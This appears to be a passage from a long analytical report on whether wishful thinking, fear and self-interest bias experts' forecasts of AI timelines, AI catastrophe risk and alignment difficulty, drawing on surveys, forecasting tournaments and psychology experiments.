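| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

These researchers did not always place AI twenty years away, as the joke has it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the evidence for that pattern comes from a limited dataset. The forecast date also moved 19 years earlier over eight years, which suggests that the 2016 forecasts were too late, judged by what later researchers believed. Wanting AI would not lead to this. It also would not lead to the sudden 12-year drop between 2022 and 2023, unless researchers suddenly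 began to want AI much more.

Revisions are weaker evidence than outcomes, however. Each survey reached different people, and the later group could be wrong. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. Self-driving cars have also spread later than many people expected, so predictions about AI have not always been too slow.

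Predictions about particular abilities are easier to check. In October 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model (adapt it with further training). By 2026, coding systems were doing very similar work. The forecast was probably somewhat late, though a 50% chance by 2028 was quite compatible with AI gaining these abilities by 2026.

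Forecasters seem to expect AI progress to slow down even when they forecast fast progress in the short term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, about the longest software task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of human expert work. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, was 1.5 hours.

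| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Median year for 8 hours | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Implied doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 93 months |

The last two columns are simple arithmetic and take each year to mean the end of that year. Medians from different questions need not be consistent with each other, and progress may well slow for good reasons, such as a shortage of money or computing power. Still, someone whose desire for AI determined their forecast would hardly assume that progress will become several times slower from January 2027. Superforecasters also gave earlier dates than the experts, although the experts are probably more enthusiastic about AI.

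Other causes could make people forecast advanced AI too late. People underestimate exponential growth, and some may dread the result, as Turing thought. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) adds that academics became wary of bold predictions after the AI winters. A wary researcher might privately expect AI in 2045 but say 2060, which would be cautionary reporting, or might come to believe 2060. This wariness could explain why academics in the 2025 interviews were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies, but so could selection or the companies' better knowledge of their own unreleased systems.

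The record does not rule out some desirability bias, because wishing for an outcome can also make an overly late forecast more accurate. That may have happened to the enthusiasts whom Kelly suspected of forecasting their own rescue. In 2007 he gave 2040 as the average predicted date for the singularity, only two years before the date of 2042 that AI researchers gave in 2024 for a less dramatic milestone.

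## Whether hopes and fears shift estimates of catastrophe and alignment difficulty

People who agree that powerful AI is coming can still disagree by a factor of more than a hundred about how likely it is to destroy humanity. Hopes and fears might contribute to this disagreement. Its size depends on the question and on who answers it.

### How far apart the estimates are

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Participants argued in online teams and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. In the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause is 6% among specialists and 1%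 among superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%, according to the machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study from April and May 2023 in which 11 specialists who were worried about AI spent eight weeks exchanging arguments with 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Both groups forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap.

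The newest large survey of AI researchers, from December 2024, asked about the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment without setting a date. Portfolio reports that when the survey team pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

| Forecast | Higher estimate | Lower estimate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
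| Extinction from AI by 2100 (2022) | Specialists, 3% | Superforecasters, 0.38% | 8 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 (2023, before discussion) | Worried group, 25% | Sceptics, 0.10% | 333 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 (2023, after discussion) | Worried group, 20% | Sceptics, 0.12% | 208 |
| Extinction or disempowerment, no date (2024) | Upper quartile, 25% | Lower quartile, 1% | 33 |

The institute picked those 22 people because they disagreed, so the ratios in the hundreds are not typical of forecasters. The tournament and the researcher survey are better evidence of the spread that needs explaining.

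Some panels produce higher figures because they define catastrophe more broadly. In *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, panellists gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Their definition included any event that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so someone could expect several catastrophes and still think extinction is almost impossible.

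### Whether a bias of the measured size is enough

In natural settings, wishes shifted probability estimates by an average of 0.20 standard deviations. Catastrophe estimates in the December 2024 survey had quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% and a mean of 18.3%, which fit a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. A bias of 0.20 standard deviations would then be about 4.4 points, less than a fifth of the 24.9-point gap between the two groups at the start of the 2023 study.

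The same calculation doesn't work for estimates as low as those in the tournament. It seems to explain the whole disagreement between the specialists and superforecasters on AI, since they were only 2.6 points apart. But wishful thinking cannot lower an estimate of 0.38% by 4.4 points, and the standard deviation of 22 points comes mostly from researchers who gave very high answers.

Small probabilities are better compared as ratios. According to Hanania, researchers' estimates in the 2022 survey were spread roughly evenly from 0.1% to 100% on a logarithmic scale, on which 1% is as far from 10% as 10% is from 100%. Estimates spread that way have a standard deviation of 0.87 powers of ten. A standardised difference of 0.20 is then 0.17 powers of ten, which multiplies or divides an estimate by about 1.5. Moving from the superforecasters' 0.38% to the specialists' 3% would take about five successive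 shifts of that size, and moving from 0.10% to 25% would take nearly 14.

Even this gives wishes too much credit for the gap. Both groups presumably want humanity to survive, so that wish could push their estimates apart only if it biased one group more than the other.

However, a small bias could add up if a forecaster reaches her estimate in several steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things: AI far more capable than people, goals that conflict with human survival, the ability to kill everyone, and a society that fails to respond in time. If she gives each a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, her estimate is 0.5⁴, or 6.3%. If hope divides her odds at every step by 1.5, each chance becomes 40% and the estimate falls to 2.6%. If fear multiplies the odds by 1.5, each chance becomes 60% and the estimate rises to 13%. The two estimates differ by a factor of five, which is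 not far short of the tournament's factor of eight. A gap this large requires the hopeful and fearful forecasters to err in opposite directions at all four steps, and nobody has measured whether wishes affect each step separately.

The 2023 study offers some evidence against a pervasive bias. Besides the forecasts for 2100, participants estimated the chance that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being. The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, an odds ratio of 1.6. The participants had the same hopes and fears as before, but most of their disagreement vanished when the question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. Much of the original gap therefore seems to be about when the harm would come and whether it would be total.

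But people can also cope with a danger by placing it far in the future. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045. The sceptics did not sound reassured, however. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and others said that even their low estimates justified a strong government response.

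AI models give much more uniform estimates than people do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to a question that AI researchers had also answered. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models learned from much the same text, including news reports of surveys with medians of 5% and 10%, so they may be repeating a familiar figure. Their agreement therefore does not show that hopes and fears cause the wider spread among people.

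### The same people expect other disasters

Tournament participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also gave higher estimates, on average, for nuclear weapons and biological threats. These risks are partly connected, since AI might help someone engineer a virus, but the groups also disagreed about non-engineered pandemics. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reproduces the tournament's final medians for pandemics, and a reader's comment under the institute's announcement gives the medians for nuclear extinction.

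| Event by 2100 | Specialists in that danger | Superforecasters | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 8.1 |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.5 |
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | 10.25% | 4% | 2.7 |
| Any other pathogen kills over 1% of people | 8.14% | 3.62% | 2.4 |

The institute says that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. In odds, they were about as far apart on nuclear extinction as on AI extinction. Each row of the table covers different specialists, so these gaps are not evidence that AI specialists are unusually gloomy. They fit both the selection effect and the possibility that specialists know more. The two groups also came from different circles. About 42% of the specialists and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective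 altruism movement, many of whose members give priority to preventing human extinction.

A person who fears one disaster tends to fear the others, so this correlation within individuals needs a different explanation. At least four are possible, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What else it predicts about people with high estimates |
|---|---|
| Temperament | They expect worse results than others in the near future too |
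| Shared assumptions | They expect faster change of every kind, including good kinds |
| Caution | They give lower estimates when nobody will act on the answer |
| Use of small numbers | Their estimates fall sharply if they answer in odds, such as 1 in 10,000 |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. This counts against a gloomy temperament as the cause, since gloominess should affect short-range forecasts too. It does not rule out a bias that appears only when nobody can check the answer, and Karger and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views when embarrassing feedback became less likely. This explanation applies to sceptics as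 well as believers, and a person can look for confirming evidence without wanting the conclusion to be true.

Researchers have speculated about personality but do not seem to have measured it in these groups. In the 2023 study, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the worried participants, and met more deadlines, so the institute suggests that they may be more conscientious. Early readers of the report suggested that the worried participants may be more open to new experiences. In the tournament, 51% of specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. A commenter similarly thought that specialists who agreed to spend months arguing about the end of the world were probably unusually open to strange ideas.

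Shared assumptions have somewhat better support. In the 2023 study, the sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. People who think the world can change fast should also expect more from welcome technologies, and in the tournament the specialists did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts made in 2022 with later results. Specialists' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters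 expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

The specialists did better on AI. On four tests of AI ability, they had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. On both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected more change than the superforecasters did, whether or not it was welcome. This pattern is hard to explain by temperament, but it is only a difference between groups, and specialists in climate technology may not think like specialists in AI. Expecting rapid change also does not explain the disagreement about natural pandemics. Explaining that would require participants to share another assumption, such as that civilisation is fragile.

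The explanation that forecasters raise their estimates out of caution has a different weakness. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range estimates would be. Someone who sincerely believes 10% could easily assume that other sensible people do too, but someone who believes 5% and says 10% out of caution has no particular reason to think that others privately agree with the higher figure. This suggests that most of the high estimates were sincere, although participants may also have expected others to be cautious in the same way.

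A mundane explanation is that some people use small numbers more readily than others. A person who writes 5% when she means "possible but unlikely" will do so for every disaster, and her answers will look consistently pessimistic next to those of someone who writes 0.05%. According to a discussion under the tournament announcement, estimates of extinction risk in a survey of the public were about six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it would be smaller for tournament participants, who were used to probabilities or already had considered views. Nobody had tested this.

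Forecasters' records have not yet shown which group is biased. On the 38 tournament questions with known answers, accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, and specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risk estimates for every catastrophe. But people can predict others' forecasts well by knowing what most participants think, and the majority can be wrong.

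### Hope and fear in the same person

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, about a third of all the researchers were optimists who still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and most of the pessimists gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. These researchers do not fit the affect heuristic, which implies that people judge AI by a general feeling, so those who expect great benefits should see little danger.

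The figures are not a clean test of whether people who rate the risk higher rate the benefit lower. Each researcher divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, so giving more to one left less for the others. Even so, many put substantial probability on both extremes. But 5% is a low threshold and a round number, so a researcher who gave it may have meant only that she could not rule out a disaster.

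The median estimate of extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and December 2024 surveys, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median can jump this much when only a modest share of respondents change their answers. Researchers' hopes for humanity presumably stayed the same, so desirability bias does not explain the rise. Events or a change in who replied are more likely explanations.

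How fast people want AI to develop does seem to be related to how much they fear it. In Field's survey, how soon experts wanted AGI was among the strongest correlates of how serious they thought the risk was. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. About a third preferred slower progress in December 2024, but the surveys asked different questions and may have reached different people. Fear may also have caused the wish to slow down, rather than the reverse.

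The public also combines fear of AI with appreciation of it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Of those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. If chatbot users were as worried as the full sample, at least 38% of them held both views (53% + 85% − 100%). But users may be less worried than non-users, and someone who finds a chatbot useful for drafting emails may not expect great benefits from more advanced AI. A proper test would ask the same people to rate the future benefits and dangers of the same technology on separate scales.

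### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey both before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. About 180 people attended. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13.

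The main question was how likely AI would be to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
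|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The 15 people who knew only a little changed their estimates most, with nine raising them and none lowering them. Presumably none of the 15 wanted humanity to die, yet the nine moved towards that unwelcome conclusion within about an hour, so any resistance they felt was not strong enough to stop them.

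That is compatible with a considerable desirability bias. If the arguments justified a rise of 20 points, a group that moved 12 points resisted unwelcome evidence, and if they justified a rise of 5, the group overreacted. Nobody knows which happened, because there was no comparison event where an equally good speaker argued that AI would be safe. The election study by Tappin and colleagues could detect a bias only because it included both welcome and unwelcome news.

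The audience was also very unusual, starting with an average of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. Part of that difference comes from the wording, because the condition that companies proceed unimpeded rules out government intervention. The ranges and the gap of more than two years between the surveys probably mattered too. But most people who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title probably already take its argument seriously. The 34-point difference is more than five times the average change during the event.

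Some features of the event may have exaggerated the change. After a persuasive talk, people may have felt that they were expected to give a higher answer, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to leave early and so be missing from the analysis. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper. The apparent reversal among experts comes from two people who lowered their estimates.

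Kestin and Soares also found that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident, and they take this as evidence that people had really updated their beliefs. This evidence is weak, because people swayed by an eloquent speaker also feel surer afterwards. Even if people sincerely changed their minds, their new estimates may not be more accurate.

Field's survey included a controlled experiment, with less striking results. He randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four short texts. These included a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, an explanation of the risks by Stuart Russell, and, as a control, a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction. Experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small for Field to be confident that the texts had caused it, and contrasting texts had similar effects.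 Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading. Reading a text for a few minutes is also much less likely to persuade someone than spending an evening with its author.

Together with the 2023 study, this suggests that people who already know the arguments are harder to persuade, whichever side they are on. It does not show whether their wishes make them so, because someone who has weighed the arguments for years has good reason not to change her mind when she hears them again.

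### Alignment difficulty

There is very little evidence on whether wishes affect judgments of alignment difficulty. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned some people a reason to hope that alignment is easy and then asked participants how hard they think it is.

Catastrophe estimates are a poor substitute for direct questions. In the 2023 study, both groups thought that AI would surpass people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. Nearly all of their disagreement therefore concerned what would follow. The institute traces it to four issues:

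- how long AI will take to become far more capable than people in every field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone
- how well society will respond

Only the question about goals is closely related to alignment difficulty. A sceptic could think that alignment is extremely hard and still give a very low catastrophe estimate, because she doubts that any AI could kill every person on Earth. The events that would most change the worried group's estimates mostly concerned alignment and alignment research, while those that would most change the sceptics' estimates mostly concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power.

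Field asked experts more directly, having them rate their agreement from 1 to 5. Those who wanted AGI soon and those who never wanted it differed widely in their beliefs about the off switch. He also broke the results down by occupation, which gives a rough check on whether self-interest explains such beliefs.

| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
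| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

People who build AI have the most obvious reason to believe that it is easy to control. Industry respondents were more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but less likely to trust that AI could be switched off. Both differences are small, and only about 16% of respondents worked in industry, so neither is good evidence for or against an effect of self-interest. Safety researchers differed much more from both groups. Self-interest could explain this, because their work matters more if alignment is hard, but people who already believed it was hard may also have been more likely to enter the field.

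Knowledge may matter more than interest. Among experts who knew the term *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those who knew less about it. Field suspects that many experts are sceptical of the risks because they have not read the research. But the causation could run the other way, if people who already worry about control seek out research on it. Experts who are eager for AGI may also avoid reading about the obstacles, so that their wishes shape their views through the evidence they choose to look at. That would be motivated reasoning, but in a single survey it would appear only as a lack of knowledge.

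## What a forecaster's hopes and interests show about the forecast

In Field's survey, people who build AI tended to call its dangers overstated, and safety researchers rarely did. The usual accusation turns a pattern like this into an argument about one person:

1. She wants a claim to be true, or profits when others believe it.
2. Such motives make people believe a claim more strongly.
3. So she believes this claim more strongly than the evidence warrants.
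4. So everyone else should discount what she says.

Critics cite forecasters' interests to cast doubt on both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts. For example, an optimist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% might work at an AI company and own shares in it, while a pessimist who puts it at 40% might have made a career in AI safety.

### The accusations and their mirror images

Critics of people with short timelines mostly point to money. A founder who promises human-level AI in ten years will probably raise more than one who promises it in fifty, and a warning that a rival is close helps to justify spending still more. Critics of pessimists focus more on psychology, and some attribute experts' fear of extinction to a general foreboding about the future combined with motivated reasoning. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong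 by a neuroscientist who studied cognitive biases before moving to alignment research, suggests that both sides may have motives. Optimists may enjoy looking forward to a bright future, while pessimists may be attached to "identities as farsighted or willing to look doom in the face".

Forecasters who expect AI soon and those who expect it late can both be accused of self-interest. Many people who expect AI soon work at universities or nonprofits and own no shares in AI companies, but these institutions also sell advice, which is worth more if a new technology is dangerous. Researchers who remember the AI winters have an interest in predicting late dates, because the field lost its funding after earlier promises were broken. Finding an interest behind a forecast is therefore weak evidence against it.

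People with a stake in a forecast can also be right. Executives who said in 2019 that the world was underrating AI had a financial stake in the claim, and AI has since become more useful than many of their critics expected.

Foreboding is not a motive, so it needs separate treatment. Sharot, whose work started the dispute over good and bad news, has found that people tend to be hopeful about their own lives and gloomy about society. An AI catastrophe would destroy both, so this pattern could raise or lower a forecaster's estimate of the risk.

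### Reading the wish off the forecast

Critics seldom have independent evidence of what a forecaster wants, and they may be inferring it from the forecast. Olga Stavrova, a social psychologist at Tilburg University, describes experiments testing whether people do this in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In one, 300 Dutch students read about a referendum on a law that would let the government spy on citizens online. Half read about an expert who expected the law to pass, and half about one who expected it to fail. The students thought that the expert who expected it to pass was more in favour of the law, would vote for it and had more conservative views. In another experiment, with about 200 Americans, people thought that someone who forecast a snowy winter wanted more snow. They drew similar conclusions from forecasts about a film's success, falling crime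 and the legalisation of same-sex marriage.

People do tend to expect what they want, and Stavrova accepts that observers who infer a person's wishes from her forecast are often right. But a critic can't use a wish inferred this way as a reason to doubt the forecast. If a pessimist puts the chance of doom at 40%, and the critic concludes from this that she is attached to the idea of doom, it is circular to then explain the 40% by the attachment. The critic needs separate evidence of the wish, such as what the pessimist stands to lose if the danger turns out to be small.

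In Stavrova's third experiment, participants read about Jack, described as an ardent supporter of an invented political party. Those who read that Jack thought his party had little chance of winning doubted his loyalty despite this description. An engineer at an AI company who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40% may likewise look disloyal to colleagues, and so may a safety campaigner who puts it at 2%. Forecasters who know this have a reason to state the figure their side expects.

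Observers also expect wishes to distort beliefs, and in some settings they expect too much distortion. Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman, in *So good it has to be true*, showed 100 people a game in which a marble fell through a board of pegs into one of two bins. A character, Josh, could win or lose money depending on the bin. Participants estimated how likely Josh thought the marble was to land in a given bin, first with no money at stake and then with a sum chosen by a spinning wheel. They thought Josh would rate a bin about 6 percentage points more likely if it won him money and about 5 points less likely if it lost him money.

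Participants thought Josh's wishes biased his probability judgments, but this bias was almost absent from the pooled experiments on games of chance. The two kinds of study are only roughly comparable, because people in the card games usually knew the exact odds, whereas Josh had to judge them by eye. Still, anyone who feels sure that a rival's estimate is wishful may be overestimating how strongly wishes affect probability judgments.

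Participants expected Josh to be equally biased whether $5 or $50 was at stake. They may have been right about this, since a larger threatened loss made little difference to the bias in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments. So a shareholder with a hundred times as much money in AI as another is not necessarily a hundred times as biased.

### What happens to people who take a side

The optimist and the pessimist both hope for an outcome and argue for a position as part of their work, and arguing for a position can change what a person believes. Field experiments at debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random, have found that debaters come to believe the side they were given. Their earlier opinions cannot explain this, because the assignment was random. Similarly, the private guesses of Bottom and Paese's negotiators drifted towards whatever helped them bargain.

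Even an arbitrary allegiance can affect people's judgments. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* describes a 2026 experiment by Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, who gave people a personality test, told them falsely that the result matched a particular national character, and put them on that country's team. The teams were random, yet they had a small but clear effect on people's judgments. An older experiment by Dawson and colleagues showed that people look harder for flaws in a conclusion they dislike. It used the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people check cards that could confirm the rule and neglect those that could refute it. Normally about 15% chose correctly, but about half did when the rule implied that they might die early or confirmed an unflattering stereotype about them.

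An advocate paid to say that AI is safe will probably come to believe it somewhat more, and so will one paid to say that AI is dangerous. Neither has to lie, so a critic who calls the forecast a scam is probably wrong about the advocate's intent, even if the forecast is biased. For the same reason, an advocate's sincerity doesn't show that the estimate is sound.

Unlike the debaters, professional advocates usually choose their side, and many chose it because they already held the belief. The pessimist may have estimated 40% before anyone offered her a salary. Advocates also argue for years instead of an afternoon, which might strengthen self-persuasion, or weaken it by exposing them to enough good objections. No experiment described here followed advocates for that long.

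One way to check whether a pessimist's job has influenced her forecast is to compare it with an estimate she recorded before she joined the field. If both are 40%, her salary doesn't explain the figure. If the earlier one was 5%, her job may have raised her estimate, but so may what she has learned since.

Knowing the subject does little to protect people from motivated reasoning. In a Taber and Lodge study described in the LessWrong essay, people with the strongest views and the most political knowledge spent 25–50% longer on unwelcome arguments than on welcome ones, and most of the extra time went to finding fault. Across such research, people rate the same evidence about half a point higher on a seven-point scale when it suits them. A meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.92 for choosing to read agreeable over disagreeable material. All of this applies as much to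 an optimist's critics as to the optimist.

### From people in general to one person

Interests may sway people on average without having swayed a particular forecaster. In the shock experiment, most people leaned away from the dangerous answer, but a minority leaned towards it. The LessWrong essay also cites a 2025 proof by Little that biased and unbiased reasoning can always look the same when researchers don't know people's earlier beliefs and know only a stand-in for their motives, such as their political party. A forecaster's job is the same kind of stand-in, so an employer's name alone can't show that a 2% estimate is biased.

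A more careful argument for discounting doesn't require proof of bias. In the philosophical paper *God and the Girl*, Diane wants to know whether Mary loves Tom. Tom believes she does, and Peter believes she doesn't. Diane knows nothing about either man's evidence, but she knows Tom is more likely to want Mary's love than Peter is to want Mary not to love Tom. She should bet on Peter, because his judgment is less likely to be biased.

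By this reasoning, if Diane knew nothing else, she should trust a pessimist about AI more than an optimist. Both want to avoid a catastrophe, but the optimist expects none, while the pessimist thinks one is fairly likely. To reject this conclusion, a critic of pessimism has to show that the pessimist has another motive, such as her standing or income, that outweighs her wish to survive. The evidence on assigned sides makes such a motive plausible but doesn't measure its strength.

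Diane's rule applies only because she knows so little. Forecasters of AI publish their reasons, and a listener who knows those reasons can do better than compare motives. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about present facts or values.

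Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are near opposite ends of the range of catastrophe estimates, though both consider extinction unacceptable and they agree about the current state of AI. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and he expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine and says humanity would get no second chance. Listeners can examine these arguments without knowing what either man wants, for example by asking how quickly past breakthroughs spread or whether anybody has kept complex software free of errors for decades.

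The speakers may still be biased. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why people argue as they do, and they warn that the reasons someone gives may not be the ones that produced the opinion. Forecasts and causal claims are also harder to check than claims about present facts, so on Kunda's account they are the most open to wishful thinking. A motive is better used to decide which premises to examine first. For the optimist, those are the ones his employer would most like to be true.

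### Researchers on their own motives

Some researchers have described such motives in themselves. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* describes how motivated reasoning delayed the essay itself. Its author cared a great deal about the subject and feared that a bad essay would turn readers against the subject, so working on the essay felt unpleasant. The author also reports tending to list objections as soon as an unwelcome argument comes up, like the participants in the Taber and Lodge study.

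These reports make the process believable, but they are poor evidence of how common it is or which side it affects more. If Kunda is right that motivated reasoners feel objective, an honest researcher may have little to report. People are also more likely to detect a motive behind a belief they have given up. A researcher who once ignored the danger and now fears it can easily say that pride in his work blinded him, but he is unlikely to say that he is afraid because he wants to seem responsible. A researcher who moved from fear to calm could just as sincerely find a motive behind his earlier fear. Collecting such reports would therefore show which way researchers had been changing their minds, but little about which belief was more biased.

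### Statements against interest

If motives make a forecast less credible, a forecast that goes against the speaker's motives should be more credible. In an example from Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman, a woman learns little when her uncle, a Chicago Cubs fan, announces that this is the Cubs' year. She learns much more if her aunt, who has always supported the Yankees, agrees that the Cubs look better, because it must have taken strong evidence to overcome the aunt's hopes.

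Researchers tested whether people give more weight to a prediction that goes against the speaker's hopes. They asked 35 participants to estimate a football team's chances in a fictional tournament. Participants saw the results of the last five matches between two teams and then heard a fan predict the winner. The prediction moved their estimates more when the fan had wanted the other result. The sample was small, and participants were not judging an expert or a technology, but it is sound to give such predictions more weight if the observer is right about what the speaker wants.

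That condition is hard to meet for the heads of AI companies who called for slower AI development in September 2026. A company that sells AI seems to lose money if progress slows, which could suggest that its head has seen something alarming. But an agreed slowdown could also benefit the leading companies by keeping rivals from catching up. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful advertises its power, and a company that expects regulation may want to help write it. The heads of these companies also want to survive, so fear and commercial advantage could both be motivating them.

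How much the listener should learn depends on which reading is right. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the current pace is very dangerous. The table uses illustrative probabilities for three kinds of speaker.

| Speaker | Calls for a slowdown if the danger is real | Calls for one if it is not | Her 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Loses by calling for it | 60% | 5% | 57% |
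| Gains by calling for it | 90% | 60% | 14% |

A forecast is most persuasive when the forecaster stands to lose by making it, because he would rarely do so without good reason, whereas a forecaster who stands to gain would often make it anyway. The same forecast can therefore justify a large change of mind or almost none, depending on the forecaster's interests.

Speakers' later actions help show whether their warnings are sincere or strategic. A company loses little by calling for everyone to slow down if nobody does. A company that delays its own product while its rivals carry on gives up revenue, which is harder to explain as strategy, although it might also delay because the product isn't ready. An employee who resigns and gives up shares to issue a warning also loses money by speaking.

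A forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% might think that high enough to justify slowing AI development, as several sceptics in the 2023 study thought about even smaller risks. It would therefore be a mistake to infer a figure like 40% from a forecaster's call to slow down.

Statements against interest are also likely to be overrepresented in public because they are surprising. Journalists are more likely to report that a company head has warned about AI, or that a veteran safety researcher has decided the danger is small, than that someone still says what their employer would like. Anyone who counts such statements in the press without asking how many people continue to hold the expected views will overestimate how common both kinds are.

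### How far to move a stated 2% or 40%

A reasonable discount for bias starts from the effects measured in experiments. In the darts experiments, wishes shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.5. A factor of 3 is a guess that allows for much stronger wishes and for bias that enters at several steps of an argument. To undo a bias, the listener divides the forecaster's odds by the factor if the bias raised them and multiplies if it lowered them. The pessimist has two columns because her career might have raised her estimate and her dread of the outcome might have lowered it.

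| Assumed effect on the odds | Optimist's 2% becomes | Pessimist's 40% becomes, if career raised it | Pessimist's 40% becomes, if denial lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.2% | 38% | 42% |
| 1.5 | 3.0% | 31% | 50% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 18% | 67% |

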